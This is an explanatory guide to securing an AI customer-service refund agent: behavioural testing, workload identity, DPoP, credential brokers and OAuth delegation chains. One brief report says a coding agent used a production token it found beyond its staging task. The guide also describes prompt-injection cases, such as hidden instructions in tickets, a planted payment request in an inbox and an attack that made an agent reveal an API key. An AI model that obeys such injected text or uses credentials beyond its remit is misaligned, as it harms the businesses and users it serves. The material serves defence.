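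The solver can also compare the old rules with the new ones. If a developer only meant to tidy the rules, any request that gets a different answer should block the release. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, the developer of a to-do list application rewrites a rule that bans interns from creating lists. The new version also stops interns from seeing lists they already own, and the solver finds a request that shows the difference.

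### Testing what the agent does within its rules

Formal analysis can prove that the rules never let the agent issue a €5,000 refund on its own. This guarantee holds only if the enforcement point checks every request and the shop supplies correct facts about the order and the customer. The analysis cannot determine whether a customer's kettle arrived broken, or whether the agent will accept a false claim and issue a €90 refund that the rules permit.

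Testers can only sample that kind of behaviour, by running the agent many times and counting failures. AWS likewise considers regression tests, which check that software still works after a change, necessary but insufficient for systems built on language models. It recommends adding behavioural tests and deliberately attacking the system.

The shop's testers would connect the complete agent to a copy of the payment system that moves no money. They would send it tickets with hidden instructions, false claims of damage and other people's order numbers. Before they begin, they would have to define a failure, such as any refund a trained employee would have refused. They should also count the attempts that the rules blocked, which cost the shop nothing but show how much it relies on the rules.

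Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A perfect test result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. For a much busier agent that completes 10,000 runs a day, this would mean as many as 100 failures daily. Testers can estimate the upper bound on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of clean runs. To lower that bound to one failure a day at this volume, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

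The bound holds only if the runs are independent and live tickets resemble the test tickets. If the testers sent 300 slight variations of one trick, they would learn much less than from 300 independent runs. Ordinary customers probably write tickets like those in the test, but attackers look for whatever the testers left out. An attacker who finds a wording that works can send it repeatedly, and the failure rate on his tickets could then be close to 100 percent, however low it was in testing. The access rules still apply to his tickets, so his gains depend mainly on the €100 limit, the hourly limit and how quickly someone notices.

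### Sign-off

The agent's owner, the head of customer service, probably can't read Cedar. She needs a plain-language account of which requests the rules now allow and which of those the previous rules refused.

A user study in the 2025 paper by Vatsa and colleagues suggests that such an account helps reviewers a great deal. Participants reviewed changes to cloud access policies, either from the raw text or with a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and uses a language model to make the result readable. The tool rejects the model's version if it differs too much from the calculated one. On the hardest task, accuracy was 39 percent with the raw text and 93 percent with the tool. The researchers tested their own tool on cloud policies, so the shop can't expect exactly the same improvement with Cedar.

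The owner also has to decide whether the agent should issue any refunds without a person's approval at first. AWS recommends that people initially make the final decision on financial transactions, and that a company give the agent more freedom, one type of operation at a time, as records show that its recommendations match their decisions. By that standard, €100 is a high limit for a first release. AWS shares NIST's concern that people may approve requests by reflex, which is a reason not to send every small refund to a person for long. The shop could begin with a limit of €20 and, when the records justify it, raise the limit by changing one number in each of the two Cedar rules and running all seven steps again.

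## Build: giving the agent its own short-lived credentials

The release pipeline's first step blocks any file that contains a working credential. The refund agent still has to prove its identity to the systems it uses, so its developers need a way to give it credentials that nobody has to store.

Suppose the payment company doesn't offer a key that permits only refunds, so the shop has written the small program described earlier to hold the full payment key. This refund service pays out money on request, so it has to verify that each request comes from the refund agent.

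### A key in a configuration file

The common shortcut is a static API key, a long random string that a service accepts as proof of permission. The developers could skip the refund service and paste the payment company's key into the agent's configuration file:

```
PAYMENT_API_KEY=live_7Qm2xV...
```

The agent's program would read this line when it starts and send the key with every request. NIST's August post acknowledges that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version working.

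Anyone who obtains the key can use it, because the payment company can check the key but not who sent it. That includes every developer who can open the file, anyone who finds a copy in a backup or a log, and any other agent that can read files on the same machine. They can perform all 12 payment operations until somebody revokes the key.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls static keys an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they are hard to rotate (replace). The shop has to find every copy of a key and change them all at about the same time, or the agent stops working, so a team that fears an outage will put this off.

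Thieves search for such keys systematically. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a group that collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts.

A vault, a central encrypted store for keys, reduces the number of copies. But the agent needs a credential to open the vault, and somebody has to store that credential too. Workload identity avoids this problem because the platform that runs the agent confirms the agent's identity.

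### From running software to access token

SPIFFE is a standard for naming running software and for the documents that prove those names. SPIRE is a program that issues the documents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes SPIRE as SPIFFE's reference implementation and SPIFFE as the recommended identity standard for companies' AI agents.

The documents rely on pairs of cryptographic keys. The holder signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. For the refund agent, the process works like this:

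1. An administrator registers the agent. The entry gives the name `spiffe://shop.example/production/refund-agent` to any program that runs on the production servers and comes from the approved image, the packaged copy of the software that passed the release pipeline.
2. On each server, a local SPIRE component proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
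3. The refund agent starts and asks the local component for an identity. It doesn't send a password.
4. The local component asks the operating system which process made the request, and asks the platform which image that process came from.
5. If the answers match the entry, the local component gives the agent a private key and a short-lived identity document, which SPIFFE calls an SVID. The document contains the agent's name and the matching public key.
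6. The agent presents the document to the shop's authorisation server and proves that it holds the private key. The server checks the document and the shop's rules, then issues an access token for the refund service.

The software obtains a new identity document before the old one expires, so nobody has to rotate credentials by hand. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, they all match the same entry and get the same name. Copies on different servers get different keys and documents, but SPIRE gives copies on the same server the same key and document. To tell copies on the same server apart, the shop has to log something else next to the name, such as an identifier the platform assigns to each copy.

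The identity document identifies the software making a request, and the access token specifies what that software may do at one service. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the document for a token when an agent acts under its own authority, as the refund agent does with tickets from the shared queue. When Marta gives the agent a ticket, the token must also identify her, which requires the run-time delegation steps.

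Services outside the shop may not accept SPIFFE documents. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its main credential for one that the other environment accepts. If a service takes only static keys, as the payment company does, somebody still has to hold the key.

### What attestation proves

Steps 2 to 4 are attestation, in which the platform checks facts about running software before confirming its identity. How well attestation proves which software is running, and where, depends on the registration entry. If the shop's entry mentioned only the production servers, any program there could obtain the refund agent's identity. Also requiring the approved image prevents this, unless an attacker can edit the entries or controls the server. Kasselman and colleagues suggest requiring several independent signals for riskier agents.

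Attestation doesn't prove that the model will behave as intended. If another company hosts the model, SPIRE checks only the shop's program that calls it. Even if the model ran on the shop's own servers, confirming that it was the approved version wouldn't show how it would respond to a new ticket.

Attestation also does not necessarily prove that the agent's instructions are intact. Checking the image covers instructions stored inside it, but if the program loads them from a database when it starts, somebody can change them there and the agent will still get its identity. The shop could compare the instructions and the tool manifest with the approved copies before it issues a credential, since Kasselman and colleagues include configuration among the signals a company may use. However, no check at this stage can cover tickets that customers have not yet written.

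Suppose one of those tickets tricks the agent into refunding the wrong order. The program and its image haven't changed, so the agent still passes attestation and can get a new token whenever it needs one. A short token lifetime therefore doesn't limit the misled agent, though it does limit a thief who has copied a token.

### Making a stolen token useless elsewhere

An ordinary access token is a bearer token. *Agentic JWT* (2025) explains that a service treats anyone who holds one as acting for its owner. A bearer token that expires in ten minutes is safer than a static key, but someone who steals it can still pass as the agent until it expires.

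DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 to deal with this. Before requesting a token, the agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request to the refund service, the software then sends a short signed statement, called a proof:

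```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://refunds.shop.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1794304800,
  "jti": "8f2c61d0",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The first two fields give the method and address of the request. The others give the time in seconds since 1970, an identifier that the software never reuses, and a hash, a short value calculated from the access token. The refund service checks that the key that verifies the signature matches the fingerprint in the token, that the details match the request, and that the proof is recent. It can also store identifiers and reject any repeats.

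A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof without the private key. A thief who has also copied a proof can reuse it only for a short time, for the same kind of request to the same address, and not at all if the refund service has recorded its identifier. If Drift's tokens had worked this way, attackers who copied only the tokens could not have used them. Google's advisory doesn't show whether the attackers could have taken the keys as well.

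According to NIST's post, DPoP mitigates many kinds of token theft. It doesn't stop an attacker who can run programs on the agent's server, because the attacker can use the private key there. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a misled agent still signs valid proofs for its requests.

DPoP has a further weakness for payments, which is that a proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where the order number and amount are. Somebody who controlled a proxy between the agent and the refund service could hold back a request for €38 and use its proof to request €90. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF working group, is drafting an alternative in which the agent signs a digest of the body too. That would suit the refund agent better, but DPoP is already a finished standard.

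### Letting the agent use a key it can't read

Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or those its tools need. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make the model disclose or misuse them. For a simple agent, it is enough for the ordinary software around the model to add the token after the model writes the tool call. For example, the model can write a call for a €38 refund without the token ever appearing in the text it reads.

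An agent that can run commands or open files needs stronger separation from the software's credentials, because it may find where they are stored. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers prompted a METR researcher's agent to reveal an API key, then used the key for three weeks.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests, keeping it out of the model's context and the agent's reach. The shop's refund service is a credential broker. When the agent requests a refund, the service checks the agent's token and proof, applies the Cedar rules, attaches the payment company's key and forwards the request. It then returns the result without the key. If METR's researcher had used a broker, the attackers could still have used the AI models through the hijacked agent, but they couldn't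 have copied the key and kept using it elsewhere.

A broker should attach each secret only to requests for one approved service. Otherwise, a malicious ticket might make the model send a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would attach the secret to it. The broker should also remove the secret from replies, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

Users can bypass the broker by typing a password into the chat. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent can also use it to ask for a password, although MCP's developers warn against requesting sensitive information this way.

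The main argument against brokers is that they collect valuable keys in one place. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) describes an October attack on OpenCode Console, which manages its users' keys for AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security company BreachLock, recommends a separate key for each project and spending caps set at the provider.

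The shop can limit this risk by using one broker for payments and another for email. The payment key is then safer in the refund service than in the agent's files. The refund service is a small program without a language model, so a persuasive ticket can't change what it does. But developers often have to write such programs themselves. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised how a tool server authenticates to the service behind it.

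### Development, test and production

The test version of the refund agent needs its own identity, such as `spiffe://shop.example/test/refund-agent`, and access only to the copy of the payment system that moves no money. Developers working on new code need a third identity with access to invented data.

Different names protect production only if every production service checks them correctly. A separate SPIRE server for testing, with its own signing keys, is safer. Production services can't verify the test identities it issues, so they reject them even if someone has written a careless rule.

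*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a failure of this boundary. Foreign attackers forged tokens with a signing key meant for consumer accounts, and business and government systems accepted them because of faulty checks. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

PocketOS's coding agent was working in staging when it found a static token that Railway accepted from anyone who held it. Separate identities alone would not have saved the company's database. Production keys also have to stay out of files that development and test agents can read.

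### Agents in build pipelines

Some companies run coding agents inside the build pipeline, where they review changes or repair failing tests. This is risky because the pipeline can often publish software, and the agent reads code and comments that outsiders may have written.

Many pipeline platforms can replace stored keys with a signed identity document for each job, which lists the job's repository and branch. A cloud provider exchanges the document for a short-lived token if it matches a rule the company has set up, called a binding. The binding has to check the branch as well as the repository. Otherwise, a job on any branch can get the token, including a branch the coding agent has just created.

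According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, an attacker took one of Railway's build credentials in October 2026. The credential was meant only for tasks such as uploading software images, but an internal system accepted it for other work. This exposed Railway's source code, where the attacker found a misconfigured identity binding. The binding led to a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' stored settings.

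The shop should run its code-reviewing agent and its release process as separate jobs with separate identities. The reviewing agent's identity may read the repository and post comments. Only the release job's identity may deploy the refund agent, and only after the head of customer service has signed off. If both ran in one job, the reviewing agent could probably use the release identity.

### Coding agents on a developer's computer

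A coding agent that runs under a developer's account inherits access to much more than the project she is working on. It can open her other projects, her keys for remote servers and any configuration files with passwords in them. If she has signed in to a cloud provider from the command line, the agent can usually run commands there as her.

| Arrangement | Files the agent can reach | Whose name the computer records | Remaining risk |
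|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own account | Nearly everything she can open | The developer's | The agent can use any key or saved login it finds |
| A separate account on her computer | Its own files and any she shares with it | The agent's | It can still use the network and any readable key |
| A sandbox containing only the project | The project folder | Depends on how she sets it up | It can misuse keys in the project and any network access she allows |

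When the agent has a separate account, the operating system keeps it out of the developer's private files, and investigators can tell its actions on that computer from hers. But if she gives the agent her logins for other services, its actions there will still appear as hers, so it needs its own credentials for those services too.

A sandbox can restrict the network as well as the files. The developer might allow connections only to the code repository and the test server. With those limits, PocketOS's agent might have been unable to call Railway. But the sandbox protects only what the developer keeps outside it, and she would lose much of the benefit if she copied her cloud login into it to make a command work. She also has to test the network limits, since Anthropic's evaluators wrongly believed their environment was closed.

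Attestation is harder on a laptop, where the developer may control the operating system that is supposed to confirm the agent's identity. According to NIST's post, many people expect cloud platforms to offer stronger foundations, including identity rooted in hardware. In a comment on the post, Atsign, which sells an identity system, describes having each agent create its own key on the machine where it runs, so that the configuration file contains only a name and no secret. A program with access to the agent's key could still use it.

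### What NIST finalised in September 2026

NIST and CISA published *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (NIST IR 8587) on 15 September 2026. It is voluntary guidance for US federal agencies and cloud providers, though co-author Ryan Galluzzo recommends it to anyone who uses tokens to manage access.

Mascellino reports a one-hour limit on access and identity tokens, after which services should reject them. Every token must name the service that should accept it (its audience), and services must reject tokens that don't. Organisations must never write tokens to logs.

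The guidance is also strict about signing keys, because anyone who steals one can forge new tokens, however quickly the genuine ones expire. Organisations should replace the signing keys of high-impact systems at least every 90 days, and those of other systems at least once a year. For systems of moderate impact and above, they should keep the keys in special hardware or isolated storage, and never store them permanently on the servers that use them. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version is less prescriptive about key protection than the December 2025 draft and focuses more on results.

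Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that cloud providers protect the signing keys and issue the tokens, while customers configure the services and review permissions. If the shop rents its authorisation server from a cloud provider, it should therefore ask the provider how it stores the signing keys, but check the audience and lifetime settings itself.

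The guidance covers AI agents' signed tokens but not the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA are still preparing guidelines. It mainly covers tokens signed with a private key, so it is less useful to a company whose agents still use static API keys.

### WIMSE and AIMS

The IETF's WIMSE group is developing common ways for software to identify itself across different platforms. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) covers credentials that combine a program's identity with a cryptographic key. The group's document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, showed seven active drafts in April 2026, and none had become a standard. The architecture document has since reached at least version 08, which was still a draft.

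Kasselman and colleagues, from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, propose a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software, that existing standards can already identify. Their draft combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth instead of inventing a new protocol. It leaves open how to work out an agent's permissions from a task written in ordinary language, which is the harder problem.

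By 9 September 2026, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a lot. The shop can safely build on SPIFFE and OAuth now, but it should keep any code that depends on the newer WIMSE formats easy to replace.

### The refund agent's token

The decoded access token for the refund agent contains these fields:

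```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/production/refund-agent",
  "client_id": "spiffe://shop.example/production/refund-agent",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "iat": 1794304800,
  "exp": 1794305400,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the agent's public key)" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorisation server, and `sub` and `client_id` both identify the agent because it is acting under its own authority. The token expires 600 seconds after the server issues it. A thief who copies it at a random moment has five minutes on average to use it, and also needs the private key to do so.

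The `aud` field restricts the token to the refund service, so the agent needs separate tokens for tickets, orders and email. If one bearer token worked for all four tools, anyone who broke into the email system could steal the agent's token and use it to issue refunds.

Ten minutes is much stricter than NIST's one-hour limit, but if the authorisation server fails, all copies of the agent will stop issuing refunds within ten minutes. With one-hour tokens, some could continue for most of an hour. The shop can accept this because a late refund does little harm. An agent whose tasks take hours would need a way to renew its access partway through, and South says the renewal has to preserve least privilege.

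Kurtz and Krawiecka advocate zero standing privilege, meaning that an agent holds no access between tasks. The shop can come close to this by having the agent's software request a refund token only when the agent is about to issue a refund. During a night without refunds, there would be no valid refund token to steal, although a program that took over the agent could still request one.

A reviewer who sees only the settings can't tell whether the systems enforce them. She should ask for records of requests that the systems refused, with token identifiers or hashes in place of the tokens themselves:

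| What the shop claims | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| No stored keys | Scan results for files, older versions, prompts and logs, with proof that the shop revoked every key it found |
| Only the approved software gets the identity | The registration entry, and a refusal when a modified image asked for the identity |
| The token expires after ten minutes | A refusal when the agent reused a token after 11 minutes |
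| The token works only at the refund service | A refusal when the agent sent it to the order system |
| A copied token is useless without the key | A refusal when a tester sent it from another machine with a proof signed by a different key |
| The model can't read the payment key | Attack tests that asked for it, and a search of the model's inputs and outputs for a harmless dummy key placed in the broker |
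| Test and production are separate | A refusal when the test agent contacted the production refund service |
| Pipeline identities are specific | The bindings, and a refusal when a job on an unapproved branch asked to deploy |

She should also ask who can edit the registration entries, change the bindings or use the signing keys. Any of those people could give another program the refund agent's identity, and that program would pass the refund service's checks.

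## Run time: passing authority from user to agent to tool

The token that the refund agent got at the build stage identifies only the agent, which is enough for tickets from the shared queue. When Marta, the support manager, gives the agent a ticket, the systems that carry out her request also need data showing that it came from her and how much of her authority she passed on. This is still true if the agent hands part of the work to another agent.

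### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and tell it which file to write debugging notes to. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

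The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write to that file, not the customer's. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

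Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own notes file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, developed an operating system built on capabilities, so he had an interest in this solution, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on the solution.

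The refund agent also has two kinds of authority, its own and whatever an employee delegates to it. If the payment system rejects a refund that the trainee requested, and the agent's software retries with the agent's own token, the refund goes through. The software should therefore choose the token based on who made the request, and treat a rejection as final. The model shouldn't choose the token, because text in a ticket can mislead it.

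Surapani and colleagues describe a confused deputy problem with two agents. A user authorises a main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance agent but omits the user's read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its request. The service identifies the caller correctly, but it can't tell that a stranger asked for the payment and the user never authorised it.

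### The chain of principals

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers. To fill all five, suppose the shop adds a sub-agent called the payout agent to work out how to return the money when, for example, a customer paid partly with a voucher. The shop has to add it to the register and give it its own identity and access rule. The payout agent also serves an agent that handles business customers' returns, so its record permits refunds of up to €300.

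| Layer | In the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| User | Marta | Starts the task and supplies authority for it |
| Operator | The shop | Chooses the tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials |
| Main agent | Refund agent | Interprets the task and chooses the steps |
| Sub-agent | Payout agent | Carries out one part of the task |
| Tool | Refund service | Performs the action |

Every action by a tool should be traceable to a user and stay within what that user delegated. The operator's policies apply too, so Marta can't use the agent for something the shop prohibits. Real delegation chains can be more complex than the table shows, because agents may delegate to each other as equals or combine work from several branches.

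The usual failure is what Surapani and colleagues call authority drift. By the time a request reaches the tool, its permission is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one the user gave. This can happen simply because the main agent leaves out the limits when it summarises the task for a sub-agent.

### One refund, two exchanges

OAuth token exchange lets a company pass authority along a chain and narrow it at each step. An agent presents the token it received to the authorisation server, which issues a different token for the next system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the procedure.

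At 10:00, Marta asks the refund agent to refund the €38 kettle that arrived broken. Her support application obtains a token intended for the refund agent and sends it along with her request. The agent reads the order, then asks the authorisation server for a token it can use with the payout agent. Without the fields that state each token's type, the request looks like this:

```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
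subject_token = (the token from Marta's support application)
actor_token   = (the refund agent's own identity token)
audience      = payout-agent
scope         = refund:create
```

The subject token represents the person the agent is acting for, and the actor token represents the agent. The shop's server also accepts Rich Authorization Requests, so the agent adds the order number and a maximum of €38. The server authenticates the agent, checks both tokens and issues the new one. The payout agent then makes a similar exchange to get a token for the refund service.

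| | Marta to refund agent | Refund agent to payout agent | Payout agent to refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta | Marta |
| Actor | None | Refund agent | Payout agent, with the refund agent listed as an earlier actor |
| Audience | Refund agent | Payout agent | Refund service |
| Scope | Read orders, issue refunds, send email | Issue refunds | Issue refunds |
| Order | Any | order-58213 | order-58213 |
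| Maximum refund | €500 | €38 | €38 |
| Expires | 10:15 | 10:07 | 10:04 |

The server uses the intersection rule from the design stage to check at each exchange that authority has not grown. At the first exchange, the lowest limit is the €38 requested. At the second, the server compares the €38 in the payout agent's token with the agent's own €300 limit, so the limit stays at €38. The first exchange also removes the permissions to read orders and send email, and neither new token expires later than the one it came from.

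The refund service receives a token with these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "marta@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/production/payout-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/production/refund-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
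    "identifier": "order-58213",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "38.00" }
  }],
  "iat": 1794304980,
  "exp": 1794305040,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the payout agent's public key)" }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the nested one identifies the agent that delegated to it. Under the standard, the refund service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. It considers only Marta and the payout agent, so it never applies the refund agent's €100 limit. If the authorisation server had copied Marta's €500 limit into each new token, the refund agent could have obtained a €300 refund by asking the payout agent for it. The server therefore has to apply the refund agent's limit when that agent makes its exchange.

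Now suppose a note on the order misleads the payout agent into trying to change the delivery address. It presents the token it got from the refund agent and asks for this:

```
audience = https://orders.shop.example
scope    = order:edit
```

The server refuses:

```json
{ "error": "invalid_target" }
```

The shop's server refuses to issue the requested token because the token the payout agent presented permits only a refund on one order. A server that checked only Marta's permissions might have granted the request, because she is allowed to edit orders.

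The shop has to configure this protection itself, because the standard allows a server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. The actor token is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the new token identifies only Marta, and the agent is impersonating her again. Each company also decides whether its server authenticates the software that requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that, without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. Cancelling Marta's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens obtained with it, which is a good reason to let those expire within minutes.

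### The Model Context Protocol's rules

If the shop offers its tools through MCP, the agent's software is an OAuth client and each tool server has to check the tokens it receives. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional, so a tool can comply with MCP without checking any tokens. The document also covers only servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that exchanges text directly with another program on the same computer should take its credentials from its environment instead.

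Where a server does use authorisation, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires audience binding, which the shop already uses for the refund agent's own tokens. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The client must name the intended server in every token request, even if the authorisation server doesn't support audience binding, although the binding won't work without that support.

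An MCP server also must not forward a client's token. If the order server needs tracking data from the delivery company, it has to get a separate token from that company's authorisation server. If it forwarded the original, the delivery company would have to accept tokens meant for another server, which would defeat the audience check.

MCP also addresses a confused deputy problem that can occur when users connect their accounts. Some MCP servers act as proxies for an outside service and use the same client identifier with that service for all their client programs. Once Marta has approved that identifier, the outside service may apply her approval to an attacker's client as well. The proxy must therefore get her consent for each automatically registered client before sending her to the outside service.

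The rules fit less well with least privilege when an agent needs more access partway through a task. The server should refuse the request and list the scopes the agent needs. The client then asks for a new token, and MCP recommends requesting both the new scopes and the earlier ones so that the client keeps its existing permissions. By the end of a long task, the token may therefore permit everything the agent needed at any point. The shop can limit this by ending the authorisation when the ticket closes.

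These rules come from the July 2026 revision of MCP. WorkOS (2026), which sells login systems, described that revision as current in September. Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the revision turned lessons from audience confusion and confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. The revision also discourages automatic registration, which South had criticised for creating large numbers of anonymous clients not linked to any accountable organisation. Clients should instead publish a description of themselves at a web address.

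MCP has required clients to send the name of the intended server since June 2025, but according to WorkOS, many developers still don't send it or don't have the server check it.

### From one company application to another

Companies rent many of their applications, and each application may have its own authorisation server. Suppose the shop keeps its tickets in a help desk that another company runs. Marta signs in to it through the shop's identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins. She would normally have to approve the agent's access to her tickets on a consent screen, and do the same for every other application.

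Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose using the existing login instead. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. The process works like this:

1. Marta signs in, and the agent's software receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The software exchanges the assertion at the shop's identity provider for a signed grant addressed to the help desk's authorisation server. The identity provider can refuse if the shop hasn't approved the connection.
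3. The help desk's server already trusts the identity provider for logins. It checks the grant and issues an access token.

The shop can then decide centrally which applications its agents may connect to, and employees click through fewer consent screens. But a mistake in the central rules can affect every employee at once. The method also doesn't help with a customer's agent, because the help desk has no reason to trust whichever company handles the customer's logins.

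Parecki and colleagues published version 04 in May 2026 as a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, so it was not yet a standard. Parecki (2026) told the group that the version included feedback from several implementers, so companies were already building it. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes a similar exchange between any two trust domains, meaning groups of systems under separate control. That draft had reached version 14 by June.

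To complete one refund, the refund service may have to call the accounts ledger, the stock system and the customer's loyalty account. A separate token exchange for each call takes time, and forwarding the agent's token would break the audience rule.

Transaction Tokens, another OAuth proposal, are meant for such chains of internal services. The service that receives the request exchanges the incoming token for a short-lived signed one, which records who started the transaction and details such as the order and the amount. The internal services pass this token along and check their own work against it. Someone who broke into the stock system couldn't change €38 to €380 without invalidating the signature. They might still use the unchanged token at other internal services, because all of them accept it, so it should expire quickly.

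Transaction Tokens were apparently still a draft in April 2026, since McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, gives published standard numbers for two other kinds of token but not for this one. McGuinness adds that the specifications don't represent the acting agent consistently across all three. A record of the payout agent's role could therefore be lost when a system converts one kind of token into another.

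### Other organisations and longer chains

South says current standards handle some cases well, such as an assistant that looks up a customer, updates a project plan and reads an internal knowledge base. All three systems share an identity provider and consistent rules, and IT administrators control the permissions. Marta's refund is almost as simple. It adds a sub-agent, but one authorisation server still handles every exchange.

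That is no longer true when agents from several organisations work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives the example of a customer's personal assistant that contacts a seller's customer service agent, which then contacts a delivery company's agent. The last system in such a chain may see only the agent that called it, not the customer or the agents in between.

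The OpenID Foundation attributes this partly to token formats that don't represent such chains cleanly, although nested `act` fields can already list every agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the gap more precisely as a lack of common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the list. Without them, a server could omit an agent and the next company might not notice.

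Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to handle the list, which differ partly in how much of the list each recipient sees. The choice matters because the delivery company may need to know that a customer made the request, while the shop may not want to reveal which agents it runs internally. The Prasad and McGuinness drafts are individual proposals, so companies can't count on other organisations supporting them.

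Even a complete list is useful only if the recipient trusts whoever signed it. The OpenID Foundation reports that companies often establish this trust through manually maintained lists of approved partners and keys, which become unmanageable as the number of partners grows. It recommends that organisations publish signed descriptions of themselves that can be traced to an authority both sides trust, and gives its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example. South notes that a workload identity system like SPIRE has to control the computers whose software it identifies, so workload identity doesn't solve the problem.

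Another difficulty is recursive delegation, in which agents pass work to other agents that may delegate it further. South wants the final service to be able to verify the whole chain of delegation back to the user, with permissions that narrow at each step. Token exchange can narrow them centrally, but every delegation then requires contacting the authorisation server. Holders of other kinds of token, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, can add restrictions without contacting anyone.

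A Macaroon does this with HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the secret or work backwards from the code to the secret. Suppose the refund service creates a token with a secret key *k* and limits it to €100, and the refund agent then restricts it to the kettle order:

s₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most €100")

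s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order-58213 only")

The refund agent receives s₁, calculates s₂ and sends s₂ and the text of both restrictions to the payout agent. The payout agent can add a restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the restriction on the order without s₁. The refund service has *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has removed a restriction.

This design enforces attenuation mathematically, whereas token exchange relies on the server's configuration. But no central record exists of the tokens that agents have derived from Marta's, so those tokens are hard to revoke if she withdraws her permission. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations each token permits, which for the refund would be one.

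Surapani and colleagues report that several early proposals narrow authority at each hop and keep a verifiable record of the delegation chain. They describe this agreement as an intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus. For a company with only a few agents, all under its own control, token exchange is the better choice because it is a finished standard and makes permission easier to withdraw.

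South identifies another gap when one agent serves a whole team. OAuth represents one user's authority at a time, but Marta and the trainee might both instruct the agent in the same chat channel. South found no widely used protocol for this. His general advice is to match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, so in a shared channel the agent should reveal only what everyone there is allowed to see.

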